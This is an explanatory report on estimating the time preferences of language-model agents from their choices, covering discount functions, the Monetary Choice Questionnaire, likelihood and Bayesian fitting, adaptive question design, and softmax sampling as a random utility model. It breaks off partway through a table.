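# Estimating the time preferences of language-model agents from their choices

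## What is a time preference, and how can choices reveal one?

Time preference is the extent to which a person, an animal or a machine values the same reward less when it arrives later. Economists study it as intertemporal choice and psychologists as delay discounting. The basic measurement in both fields is a series of choices between a smaller, sooner reward, such as $50 today, and a larger, later one, such as $60 in a month. Most people and animals are impatient, meaning they prefer to receive a given reward sooner. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024), an overview of measurement methods, gives examples of decisions that involve time preference, from watching football instead of working to education and retirement saving.

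Researchers now put the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The practical reason is that people delegate decisions to them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that models already negotiate for their users and advise households on saving. Users cannot spell out in advance how to settle every trade-off, so the model settles by default whatever the instructions leave open. A "language-model agent" is any language model set to make decisions in this way, whether in a single question or over many steps.

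Researchers infer a time preference from a record of choices because they cannot observe it directly. They must first hypothesize a rule behind the choices, since the same choices can imply different time preferences under different rules.

### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the fraction of a reward's value that remains after a delay. Multiplying that fraction by the amount A gives the present value V of a reward D days away. Most studies use one of three functions.

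The economist Paul Samuelson proposed exponential discounting in 1937:

V = A × δ^D

Here the discount factor δ is the fraction of value that remains after each period of waiting, which we take to be one day. Each additional day reduces the remaining value by the same proportion.

Psychologists mostly use the hyperbolic function, which they trace to James Mazur's work of 1987:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The parameter k is the hyperbolic discount rate, and a larger k means steeper discounting. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k, according to CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, a documentation page for clinical testing software. If k = 0.01 per day, that delay is 100 days.

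Behavioural economists tend to prefer quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson put forward in 1997:

V = A if the reward is immediate, and V = β × δ^D × A if it is not

The extra weight β, or present bias, applies equally to all delayed outcomes. A β below 1 favours the present, and the function is exponential again when β is 1.

The table shows the value of a $100 reward under each function. With these parameters, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 under all three (δ is rounded in the column headings).

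| Delay | Exponential (δ = 0.9931) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.01) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.8, δ = 0.9953) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 1 day | $99.31 | $99.01 | $79.62 |
| 10 days | $93.30 | $90.91 | $76.33 |
| 100 days | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 365 days | $7.97 | $21.51 | $14.39 |

A researcher who knew only the 100-day value could not tell these agents apart. The exponential agent discounts the remaining value by about 0.7% for every day of delay. The hyperbolic agent discounts it by about 1% for the first day but only 0.5% around the hundredth, so a year's delay reduces the reward's value much less than it does for the exponential agent. The quasi-hyperbolic agent discounts any delayed reward by a fifth, then discounts it further at a fairly low, constant rate.

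### Why some agents change their minds

Suppose each of these agents must choose between $60 today and $100 in 100 days. They all value the later reward at $50, so they all take the $60. Now suppose both rewards come a year later, so the choice is between $60 in 365 days and $100 in 465 days.

The exponential agent's choice does not change. The two options are now worth $4.78 and $3.98, so the sooner one is still worth 1.2 times as much. Adding a delay of s days to both options multiplies both values by δ^s, which leaves their ratio the same. An exponential agent who would take the $60 today would therefore also have chosen it a year in advance.

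The hyperbolic agent changes its choice as the rewards get closer. A year before the sooner reward, it values the $60 at 60/4.65 = $12.90 and the $100 at 100/5.65 = $17.70, so it plans to wait. When the $60 is 50 days away and the $100 is 150 days away, the two values are equal, at 60/1.5 = 100/2.5 = $40. After that, the agent prefers the $60. This is called a preference reversal, and it happens only because time has passed, with no new information. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*, treat the ability to produce such reversals as the hyperbolic model's main advantage over the exponential one.

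Quasi-hyperbolic agents also reverse their preference, but only on the day the $60 becomes available. Before then, β applies to both rewards and drops out, so the comparison is $60 against $62.50 and the agent plans to wait. On that day, β applies only to the later reward, and the agent takes the $60.

A low δ makes an agent short-sighted in general but does not make it abandon its own plans, so a low δ predicts neither temptation nor failures of self-control. Cheung notes that to identify present bias, a study must include some choices in which the sooner reward is immediate and some in which both rewards are delayed. Psychologists usually make the sooner reward immediate in every choice and vary the wait for the later one, up to 25 years in some studies. This design suits the hyperbolic model well but is poorly suited to the quasi-hyperbolic one.

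### How a language model answers

A language model "chooses" by a more mechanical process than a human subject ticking a box, and that process affects what the record of choices contains.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax turns the logits u into probabilities:

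P(token i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the sampling temperature, which the experimenter can often set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

To get a choice out of this, researchers force the answer into one token. Buchanan and Foster, whose own experiments concern investment risk, present two options and end the instruction with "reply with A or B only". If practically all the probability falls on the two permitted answers, the formula shrinks. For a question with the answers "now" and "later" it becomes

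P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_later − u_now) / τ))

If a model's logit for "later" is 1 higher than for the other option, it answers "later" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. The logits and the favoured answer are the same in all three cases; only the randomness differs. Temperature has the same effect when there are more options. In a worked example with four candidate tokens, *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the leading token a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2.

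A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software instead picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Asking the same question a hundred times should then yield the same answer each time, which shows which option the model favours but not by how much. The answers may still vary on a commercial service because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the mix of requests processed together or a change of model version can shift the probabilities slightly before sampling.

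To learn how strong the leaning is in an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, a researcher can run the prompt once and read the logits directly. For closed commercial models, researchers usually repeat the prompt to see how often each answer comes up. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, a study of strategic games rather than time preference, Foster (2026) collected 40 valid replies to each version of a prompt from open-weight models and 10 from commercial ones, starting a new conversation each time so that no answer could influence the next.

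The description so far assumes that the model answers immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning first, and experimenters can ask for it. Foster told the model to give only the letter of its choice in one condition, and to think step by step and end with a fixed sentence naming its choice in the other. With reasoning, the final letter is still drawn at random using the logits, but those logits now depend on all the preceding reasoning, which is itself the product of many random draws. The reasoning may focus on the larger sum in one run and on the value of having cash now in another. The probability of "later" is therefore an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written, and it can't be read from the logits of a single run. Commercial interfaces add practical obstacles. Some do not accept a temperature setting, and the ones in Foster's study returned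 summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text.

The experimenter must also decide how to word the question. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a prompt in which a user says they have been offered one sum now or another later and asks which to choose. Strictly speaking, this elicits advice rather than the model's own choice. The paper also expresses delays in days where possible, because "in a year" has calendar associations that "in 365 days" lacks.

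### Ways of collecting the choices

Most methods look for an indifference point, a pair of offers that the agent is equally likely to choose between. A researcher can then calculate the discount rate from that pair.

The standard tool in economics is the price list, or choice list, which fixes the dates and one of the amounts and varies the other amount row by row. For example, a list might offer $50 today against a sum in 30 days that rises from $50 in steps of $5. In the first row waiting earns nothing, so almost everyone takes the money today. If an agent takes the $50 today over $60 later but waits for $65, its indifference point lies between $60 and $65, which puts k between 0.0067 and 0.010 on the hyperbolic function. A narrower estimate would require smaller steps between rows.

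Titration gets more precision from fewer questions by basing each offer on the last answer. The later reward is raised if the agent takes the sooner one and lowered if the agent waits. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They fixed the sooner amount and the delay, then ran a binary search of up to 20 steps for the later amount at which the model's choice switched. If a model still chose the immediate reward when the later one was 20 times as large, they recorded that they had found no switching point.

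Because of that cap, a "no boundary" result sets a much higher lower bound on k for a short delay than for a long one. Refusing 20 times the money implies a k above 1.36 when the delay is 14 days, but only above 0.10 when it is 186 days. A binary search also assumes that there is one flip point and that answers have no noise, because a single stray answer early on discards the half of the range that contains the true value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used greedy decoding to deal with the noise.

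A third option, matching, asks the subject to name the amount that would make the two offers equally good. It is quick, and 31% of the studies reviewed in *How to measure time preferences* (2013) used it. But it produces a stated number rather than a choice, so it provides less information for the methods in this report's later sections.

Economists usually insist on real stakes when they study human subjects, typically by paying out one randomly selected choice on the date specified. They also distrust titration, because a subject who sees how it works could feign impatience early on to get better offers later. A language-model agent that gets each question in a fresh conversation has no earlier trials to exploit, but it also receives no money and does no waiting, so it is unclear whether its answers express a preference at all. The human evidence on hypothetical rewards is fairly reassuring.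 Cheung cites one meta-analysis that found that using them had no effect on measured impatience and another that found no effect on present bias, but this evidence comes from subjects who know what waiting for money is like.

### The Monetary Choice Questionnaire

Studies of language models often borrow the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which comes from Kirby, Petry and Bickel's *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999). In that study, 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age chose between money now and more money after a week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. The items are now standard in addiction research, and the PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)* reproduces all of them.

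Each item has a value of k at which it is a toss-up. Let A₁ be the amount today and A₂ the amount after D days. An agent is indifferent when the two present values are equal:

A₁ = A₂ / (1 + kD)

Rearranging gives 1 + kD = A₂ / A₁, and so

k = (A₂ / A₁ − 1) / D

The first item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The ratio is 55/54, or about 1.0185, and 0.0185 divided by 117 is about 0.00016. An agent that waits for the extra dollar must be extraordinarily patient, with a k below 0.00016. Another item offers $25 today or $60 in 14 days. The ratio is 2.4, and 1.4 divided by 14 is 0.1, so an agent that takes the $25 must have a k above 0.1. Each answer therefore shows whether k is above or below a known threshold.

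The calculation assumes that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. If the sixtieth dollar matters less to the agent than the first, part of its reluctance to wait comes from that difference rather than from the delay. For example, if value grows with the square root of the amount, the discount rate at which the $25 item is a toss-up falls from 0.1 to about 0.039. A researcher who ignored this would think the agent more impatient than it is. Researchers disagree about how much to correct for this in human data. According to Cheung, those who estimate the curvature of value from people's choices between gambles get far lower discount rates, while those who estimate it from choices over time find that value is almost linear in the amount.

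The 27 items fall at nine levels of k, and each level has one item with small rewards, one with medium and one with large. An agent with a stable k takes the money today at every level below its own rate and waits at every level above it. Its score is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the two levels on either side of the switch. The table shows one item per level and the score an agent gets if that level is the last at which it takes the money today.

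| k at toss-up | Example item | Score if the agent waits from the next level on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | $54 today or $55 in 117 days | 0.00025 |
| 0.00040 | $47 today or $50 in 160 days | 0.00063 |
| 0.0010 | $54 today or $60 in 111 days | 0.0016 |
| 0.0025 | $25 today or $30 in 80 days | 0.0039 |
| 0.0060 | $40 today or $55 in 62 days | 0.0098 |
| 0.016 | $34 today or $50 in 30 days | 0.026 |
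| 0.041 | $27 today or $50 in 21 days | 0.064 |
| 0.10 | $25 today or $60 in 14 days | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | $20 today or $55 in 7 days | 0.25 (no next level) |

An agent that waits on every item gets the lowest threshold, 0.00016, as its score. A consistent agent's score can therefore take only ten values. *Spontaneous neural activity in the three principal networks underlying delay discounting*, a brain-imaging study of 310 students, likewise describes ten choice patterns for each reward size, each with its own k.

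Real answers rarely all fit a single k. An agent may wait on one item but take the immediate money on another where waiting pays better. The scorer then tries each candidate k and keeps the one that agrees with the most of the 27 answers. If several candidates tie, the score is their geometric mean, so it can fall between the ten candidate values. The consistency score is the share of answers that agree with the chosen k. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, Kaplan's guide to scoring software, advises caution with a k that has low consistency. The software also scores small, medium and large rewards separately, because discount rates often differ with the size of the reward.

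However, an agent can be highly consistent without having a time preference. Every item mentions today's money first, so an agent that always picked the second option would score 0.00016 with perfect consistency. The scale also distinguishes poorly between respondents at either end. The PhenX Toolkit warns of a ceiling that groups very impulsive people together, and at the floor, an agent with k = 0.0001 and one that does not discount at all both choose the later money on every item.

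In the middle of the scale, the steps are so wide that agents with different discount rates can get the same score. Every consistent agent with k between 0.0010 and 0.0025 scores 0.0016, the geometric midpoint. An agent with k = 0.0011 and one with k = 0.0024 give identical answers to all 27 items, but $100 in a year is worth about $71 to the first and $53 to the second. If they were offered $60 today instead, the first would wait and the second would take the money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a score of 0.0016 for three models, Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, each with 93% consistency (25 of 27 answers). The three could share a discount rate, or their rates could differ by a factor of two or more.

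## How does likelihood fitting turn choices into a discount rate?

The scoring rule of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire treats all answers that disagree with a candidate k alike, whether the agent turned down a slightly better offer or a far better one. Likelihood fitting takes into account how much better the rejected offer was. It combines the discount function with a rule that gives the probability of each answer, then finds the parameter values that make the agent's actual answers most probable.

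### From values to probabilities

Let S be the amount on offer today and V the present value of the larger-later reward, A / (1 + kD). Molloy, Romeu and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchies Improve Individual Assessment of Temporal Discounting Behavior*, turn the two values into a probability with the logistic rule, which is the usual choice:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(V − S)))

The parameter m is the choice precision. At m = 0 the agent flips a coin, and at a very high m it almost always takes the option it values more. With m = 0.5, an agent waits 73% of the time when waiting is worth $2 more to it, and 99% of the time when waiting is worth $10 more. (Kvam and colleagues use the same formula but describe a large m as more random, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

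The rule has the same form as the softmax for a two-answer question, with m(V − S) in place of the logit difference divided by the temperature. Applying it to a language-model agent that answers in one token therefore assumes that the logit difference is proportional to V − S. If that holds, halving the temperature doubles m and does not change k.

Vincent (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation and hypothesis testing for delay discounting tasks*, replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal one and adds an error rate for slips that occur regardless of how good the offer is. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* compares the softmax with a matching rule, which does not respond to the scale of the rewards. Scale matters under the logistic rule because m is a precision per dollar. An agent that waits 75% of the time for $100 over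 $80 would wait only 53% of the time for $10 over $8 after the same delay, and practically always for $1,000 over $800.

### Finding the best k and m

Suppose a researcher asks an agent each of two questions 20 times. The agent picks $100 in 30 days over $80 now 15 times, and $100 in 90 days over $60 now 12 times. The likelihood of a pair (k, m) is the probability of exactly these 40 answers if the agent had those parameters. Software works with its logarithm, which turns a product of many small numbers into a sum:

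log L(k, m) = Σ [y_i log P_i + (n_i − y_i) log(1 − P_i)]

Here n_i is the number of times the agent answered question i, y_i is the number of times it chose the later reward, and P_i is the probability of that choice under the choice rule. The formula assumes that no answer influences another.

A computer normally searches for the maximum by trial and improvement, but this example has two parameters and two proportions, so a pair exists that reproduces both proportions exactly, and no other pair can do better. The logistic rule says that the log-odds of waiting, log(P / (1 − P)), equal m(V − S). The observed log-odds are log(15/5) = 1.099 and log(12/8) = 0.405, so

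m × (100 / (1 + 30k) − 80) = 1.099

m × (100 / (1 + 90k) − 60) = 0.405

Dividing the first equation by the second removes m. The advantage of waiting must be 2.71 times as large in the first question as in the second, which happens at k ≈ 0.00714. At that k, the agent values the two later rewards at $82.35 and $60.87, or $2.35 and $0.87 more than the money today. The estimate of m is therefore 1.099 / 2.35, or about 0.47. With these values of k and m, the log-likelihood is −24.7, compared with −27.7 for an agent that flips a coin.

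This answer requires both questions. The first equation has a solution for every k from 0 to 0.0083, because a patient but erratic agent and a less patient but precise one can both wait 75% of the time. The table shows four pairs that fit the 30-day question perfectly, along with each pair's prediction for the 90-day question.

| k | m needed for 75% at 30 days | Predicted rate of waiting at 90 days |
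|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.064 | 89% |
| 0.004 | 0.12 | 83% |
| 0.00714 | 0.47 | 60% |
| 0.008 | 1.7 | 4% |

Repeating the first question a thousand times would estimate the 75% more precisely but would not narrow the list. Adding the second question does narrow it, if its toss-up point differs from the first question's.

Standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The more steeply it falls as a parameter moves away from the peak, the smaller the standard error. In the example, the standard error is about 0.0004 for k and 0.32 for m. An approximate 95% interval for k runs from 0.0063 to 0.0079, which is quite narrow for 40 answers. The interval for m runs from −0.16 to 1.10, but a negative precision makes no sense here because the agent would then favour the worse option. Fitting log m instead keeps m positive and gives it an interval from about 0.12 to 1.8.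 Four times as many answers would halve the standard errors. However, the standard errors can't show whether the agent discounts hyperbolically, because their calculation assumes that it does. If an agent answers each question the same way every time, the likelihood may have no maximum at any finite m.

### What a prior adds, and what other agents add

Bayesian fitting starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value was before the data came in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, a distribution that describes how plausible each pair of k and m is given the data. Researchers usually report the posterior's mean or peak and a 95% credible interval.

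The prior can incorporate earlier research. Vincent based a prior on 19 studies of how the discount rate, k, falls as rewards grow. On average, k was about 43% lower when the reward was ten times larger. He made the prior for the slope of this relationship ten times wider than the studies implied, because study averages are a poor guide to how individuals vary. *An overview of Bayesian reasoning in the analysis of delay-discounting data* also builds priors from historical data.

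The prior has less influence on a parameter the more precisely the choices determine it. In the worked example, the choices determine log k to within about 0.06, so a prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 would on its own hardly change the estimate. The standard error of log m is about 0.7, so the same prior would visibly change that estimate.

With weaker data, the prior can determine the estimate entirely. Molloy and colleagues fitted 622 people separately, with a prior that treated all values of k from 0 to 10 as equally likely. Many estimates came out far above 1 and clustered around 5, the mean of that prior. This happened because the likelihood is nearly flat when k is high, where raising k further changes few predictions. For example, $50 in 90 days is worth $1.09 at k = 0.5 and $0.55 at k = 1, both less than the smallest immediate offer in the study, $2.50. The likelihood is also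 nearly flat when m is high, because an agent that nearly always takes the better option can hardly become more consistent.

In their simulations, Molloy and colleagues recovered parameters best when k was below 0.2 and m was below 1. Asking more questions narrowed the posterior, which was typically 65% as wide as the prior with 30 choices and 38% as wide with 150. They recommend asking at least two to three times as many questions as the 27 that clinical studies often use.

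Another remedy is hierarchical fitting, which estimates all agents together and learns the prior from the group. It assumes that each agent's k and m come from a common distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution too. Each agent's estimate then moves towards the group's centre, and moves further when the agent's own choices provide less information. Suppose the group has a typical k of 0.01 and log k has a standard deviation of 0.5 across agents. If one agent's choices alone give k = 0.05 with a standard error of 1 on log k, pooling lowers the estimate to about 0.014. If the standard error is 0.1, the estimate falls only to 0.047.

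When Molloy and colleagues simulated agents with known parameters, the hierarchical estimates were consistently closer to the true values than the separate ones, even with 150 choices. For the 622 real people, separate and hierarchical estimates of log k correlated at 0.96, so pooling mattered mainly for the extreme cases. Pooling also strengthened the correlation between m and a measure of disinhibited, antisocial behaviour, from −0.06 to −0.20. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, but it suggests that noise in the separate fits had hidden some of the signal.

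Pooling makes sense only if the agents are similar enough to treat as one group. Vincent fitted 15 people who had each answered 27 questions and found little difference between them, but he noted that the people could be similar or the data could be too limited to tell them apart. The same doubt would apply to a handful of language models from different developers. If one model is unusual and has answered few questions, a hierarchical fit will make it look ordinary. Pooling across several wordings of a prompt for one model may be easier to defend.

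### Which questions tell the most

The worked example gave a precise k and a vague m. The reason lies in the choice of questions. For a single answer, the information about k (the amount by which it sharpens the peak of the log-likelihood) is

P(1 − P) × m² × (dV/dk)²

The first factor is largest at indifference, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, when the agent has a 99% chance of choosing one option, because a predictable answer provides little information. The last factor measures how strongly the later reward's value depends on k. For a reward of fixed size, it peaks at a delay of 1/k, when the reward has lost half its value. The best single question for estimating k is therefore a choice between half the amount today and the full amount after 1/k days. For the agent in the example, that would be $50 today or $100 in 140 days.

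Estimating the precision m requires different questions. An offer exactly at indifference gives no information about m, because agents of every precision split evenly there. Offers are most informative about m when the agent takes its favoured option about 92% of the time. The example's two questions, at 75% and 60%, were closer to indifference than is ideal for estimating m.

A researcher needs to know roughly what k is before they can place questions near indifference. Molloy and colleagues note that a choice between $5 now and $50 in a week is useful for extremely impatient people, and a choice between $47.50 now and $50 in a year is useful for extremely patient ones. Adaptive designs solve this problem by choosing each question based on the answers so far. They pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the next answer minus the uncertainty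 that would remain if the parameters were known.

Suppose an agent's k is either 0.005 or 0.01, with equal probability, and m is 0.5. With either value, the agent would almost always take $95 today over $100 in 30 days, so the answer gives less than 0.01 bits of information about k. If the immediate sum is $82, the agent waits 92% of the time if k is 0.005 and 7% if k is 0.01. The answer then gives about 0.6 of the 1 bit needed to tell the two values apart.

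Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, compared the approach in people with a staircase method, a form of titration. They measured reliability as the agreement between estimates from two sessions on the same visit. Among 58 students on their first visit, the adaptive method reached a reliability of 0.9 within 7 questions, while the staircase had not reached it after 42. In 35 patients with substance use disorders, the figures were 11 and 27 questions. The adaptive method also separated k from choice noise better. Among the students, estimates of the two correlated at 0.47 or more under the staircase, but at no more than 0.25 under the adaptive method. Its weakness is that it depends on the range of k it considers. Some patients hit the initial upper limit of 0.1, and Ahn and colleagues had to raise it to 1 partway through the study.

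The calculations between questions can be slow. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) does them in advance by training a neural network to choose the questions. The training procedure draws a k and a noise level from the prior, simulates an agent with those values, and has the network question it. It then measures how much more probable the answers are under the true values than under several hundred other draws, and adjusts the network to increase that difference over the whole sequence of questions. The network can therefore learn to choose a question that reveals less immediately but makes later questions more useful.

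The hyperbolic-discounting example has 20 questions of the form "£R today, or £100 in D days?". The prior for the discount rate k centres on about 0.014, and 1% of answers are slips in either direction. The table gives lower bounds on the total information gained, in natural-log units.

| Way of choosing the 20 questions | Information gained |
|---|---|
| Fixed set written by Kirby | 1.86 |
| Fixed set optimised by computer | 2.52 |
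| Earlier rule-based adaptive method | 3.50 |
| Step-by-step Bayesian method | 4.45 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 5.02 |

The gap between the first and last rows means that the trained network narrows the plausible parameters to a region more than 20 times smaller. Its questions soon cluster near the indifference point. It chose all 20 questions in under 0.1 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the step-by-step method. The simulated agents obeyed the model used in training, so these figures show what is possible when that model is right. *Step-DAD* (2025) gained more information on the same task by continuing to train the network during the experiment. *TestBED* (2026), a software toolkit, includes hyperbolic discounting among its test problems.

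Shorter questionnaires cost less to run and are less tiring for people. Length matters less for a language-model agent, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Question placement still matters, because repeating a badly placed question won't make it informative.

### Rivals to the hyperbolic model

Likelihood fitting returns an estimate of k for any agent whose answers vary, even one that does not discount hyperbolically. Researchers therefore fit several models to the same choices and compare them.

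The hyperboloid model adds one parameter, s, to the discount function:

V = A / (1 + (kD)^s)

With s = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbolic function. A smaller s makes value fall faster at first and more slowly later, but half the value still remains at a delay of 1/k. Howard Rachlin's original version applied s to D alone, which made the units of k depend on s. According to *A tribute to Howard Rachlin and his two-parameter discounting model* (2023), Rachlin's model gives a unique maximum-likelihood estimate more readily than other two-parameter discount functions.

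The direct-difference model has no discount function at all. The agent compares money with money and delay with delay, then weighs the two differences:

d = w(x_L^u − x_S^u) − (1 − w)(t_L^v − t_S^v)

Here x and t are the amounts and delays of the later (L) and sooner (S) options, w is the weight on money, and u and v allow for diminishing sensitivity. The probability of waiting is a cumulative normal function of d / σ. The other parameters determine the noise σ, which is the spread that would arise if attention fell on money with probability w and on delay otherwise.

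*Money Earlier or Later?* (Ericson, White and colleagues, 2015) proposes a heuristic model in which people weight and add up the absolute and percentage differences in money and in time. With one set of weights, the model gives a 68% chance of preferring $20 tomorrow to $10 today, and a 72% chance of preferring $20 in 11 days to $10 in 10 days. The model therefore produces greater patience when both rewards are further away, which is usually taken as a sign of hyperbolic discounting, even though it contains no discounting.

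A model with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler special case of itself, so a fair comparison must charge for them. Two common criteria do so, with q parameters and n choices:

AIC = 2q − 2 log L

BIC = q log n − 2 log L

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does once there are eight or more choices. The table gives both for the 40 choices of the worked example. The direct-difference model here uses dollars and days without transforming them (u = v = 1), so only w is free. The last column gives each fitted model's prediction for a new question, $40 today or $100 in 180 days.

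| Model | Parameters | log L | AIC | BIC | Predicted rate of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | −27.73 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 50% |
| Direct difference | 1 | −24.80 | 51.6 | 53.3 | 58% |
| Exponential | 2 | −24.71 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 41% |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | −24.71 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 85% |

The exponential and hyperbolic models fit equally well because each is flexible enough to match two proportions exactly. The direct-difference model, which has no k, scores best on both AIC and BIC. The hyperbolic model scores better than a coin flip on AIC but worse on BIC. The estimate of k = 0.0071 therefore depends on a choice of model that these data cannot support, although the predictions in the last column differ enough that a third question would begin to separate the models.

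More data do not always settle which model predicts choices best. Ericson and colleagues asked 1,000 people 25 questions each, fitted the models to three-quarters of the choices and predicted the rest. Their model and two other heuristic models beat exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, reanalysed the same data and found the opposite. They fitted each person separately, gave the discounting models a choice rule based on ratios of value, and scored predictions by log-likelihood. Ericson and colleagues had mainly used average absolute error, under which overconfident predictions can score better than correct ones. If someone waits 70% of the time, predicting 100% gives an average error of 0.30, while correctly predicting 70% gives 0.42.

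The reanalysis is more convincing on scoring because it scores the models by the same standard used to fit them, but it doesn't establish that people discount. Wulff and van den Bos say that which model is best remains an open question. They point out that the study used amounts up to $101,000 but waits of at most six weeks, a poor range for telling the models apart.

Short questionnaires make it even harder to identify the right model. Kvam and colleagues simulated answers to the 27 items from hyperbolic, hyperboloid and direct-difference agents, then checked how often each criterion picked the correct model. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. BIC was right 37% of the time, the raw likelihood 41%, and two Bayesian criteria, DIC and WAIC, 47% and 51%; a trained neural network did better. BIC chose the hyperbolic model far too often because its penalty for a third parameter outweighed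 the small improvement in fit that can be detected with 27 answers. DIC had the opposite bias and labelled 73% of the hyperbolic agents as hyperboloid. These errors arise partly because the questionnaire's sooner reward is always immediate, so the answers contain little information about how sensitivity to delay changes with distance in time.

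## Do language-model choices suit likelihood methods?

Researchers who fit the logistic choice rule to people have to assume its form, because they can observe neither the value a person places on an offer nor the noise in the decision. They know more about a language-model agent that answers in one token, because the sampling software fixes the distribution of the noise and open-weight models also expose the scores behind each choice. Most of this advantage disappears when the model reasons before it answers.

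### Softmax as a random utility model

Economists have used random utility models to describe inconsistent choices since the 1970s. In these models an agent attaches a fixed utility to each option, adds a random shock to each, and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token by softmax is exactly such a model. The logits u are the utilities, and the shocks ε are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, scaled by the temperature:

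U_i = u_i + τε_i

With two possible answers, the agent picks "later" when

ε_now − ε_later < (u_later − u_now) / τ

The difference between two Gumbel shocks follows a logistic distribution, so this event has exactly the probability that the softmax formula gives for two answers. The logits of an open-weight model therefore give its exact choice probabilities.

Some sampling settings break the equivalence. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, an agent that would otherwise wait 92% of the time waits every time, so Buchanan and Foster set p to 1. They also add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space in front. Probability that goes to tokens outside the menu does less harm, because the odds between two tokens under softmax do not depend on the others. Llama 3.1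 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the menu, but researchers can discard these invalid replies.

The proof applies to every token a model produces, including the next word of a recipe. It shows that the choices have the right kind of randomness for likelihood methods, but only an experiment can show whether the logits behave like the value of anything.

### What held and what failed in twelve models

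Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Seven were open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In the main experiment, all twelve answered without reasoning. The table gives the range of scores on six tests, where 1 is perfect.

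| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability falls on the offered labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | The model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually turns into another | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | A model that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
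| Reflexivity | The model splits evenly between identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models responded sensibly to risk and return, but their choices also depended on features that should be irrelevant. On reflexivity, even the best score corresponds to a 58–42 split between identical portfolios, and six models scored below 0.01, giving almost all the probability to one of the two. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest independence score, which is what a model would get if adding the useless third portfolio always changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Time-preference questions usually have only two options, but this result suggests caution about adding a third, such as "no preference".

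Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same slot both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that required trading return against risk and in 42% of pairs that were about equally attractive. These results, reported in their appendix, contradict their main text, which says that position decides the choice only when the two portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. The position effect matters for discounting because the most informative questions about k are the ones near indifference, where position has the most influence.

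Buchanan and Foster also ran a check that is impossible with people. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion, then estimated that level from portfolio pairs not used in training. For targets of 0.0045 and 0.0001, they estimated 0.00456 and 0.000087. They say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report put both targets outside. The errors are still small, at 1% and 13%, so the method can find a preference that the model actually has.

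### From risk to discounting

Buchanan and Foster studied risk only. To apply their result to time preference, we again have to assume that the logit gap is proportional to V − S, the later reward's present value minus today's amount:

u_later − u_now = m(V − S)

Substituting this into the softmax formula gives

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m/τ)(V − S)))

Fitting the logistic rule to the answers therefore gives m/τ as the estimated choice precision. The temperature appears nowhere else, so k stays the same. The table shows this for the two questions in the earlier worked example ($100 in 30 days or $80 now, and $100 in 90 days or $60 now), assuming the original answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.

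| Temperature | Waits in 30-day question | Waits in 90-day question | Fitted k | Fitted precision |
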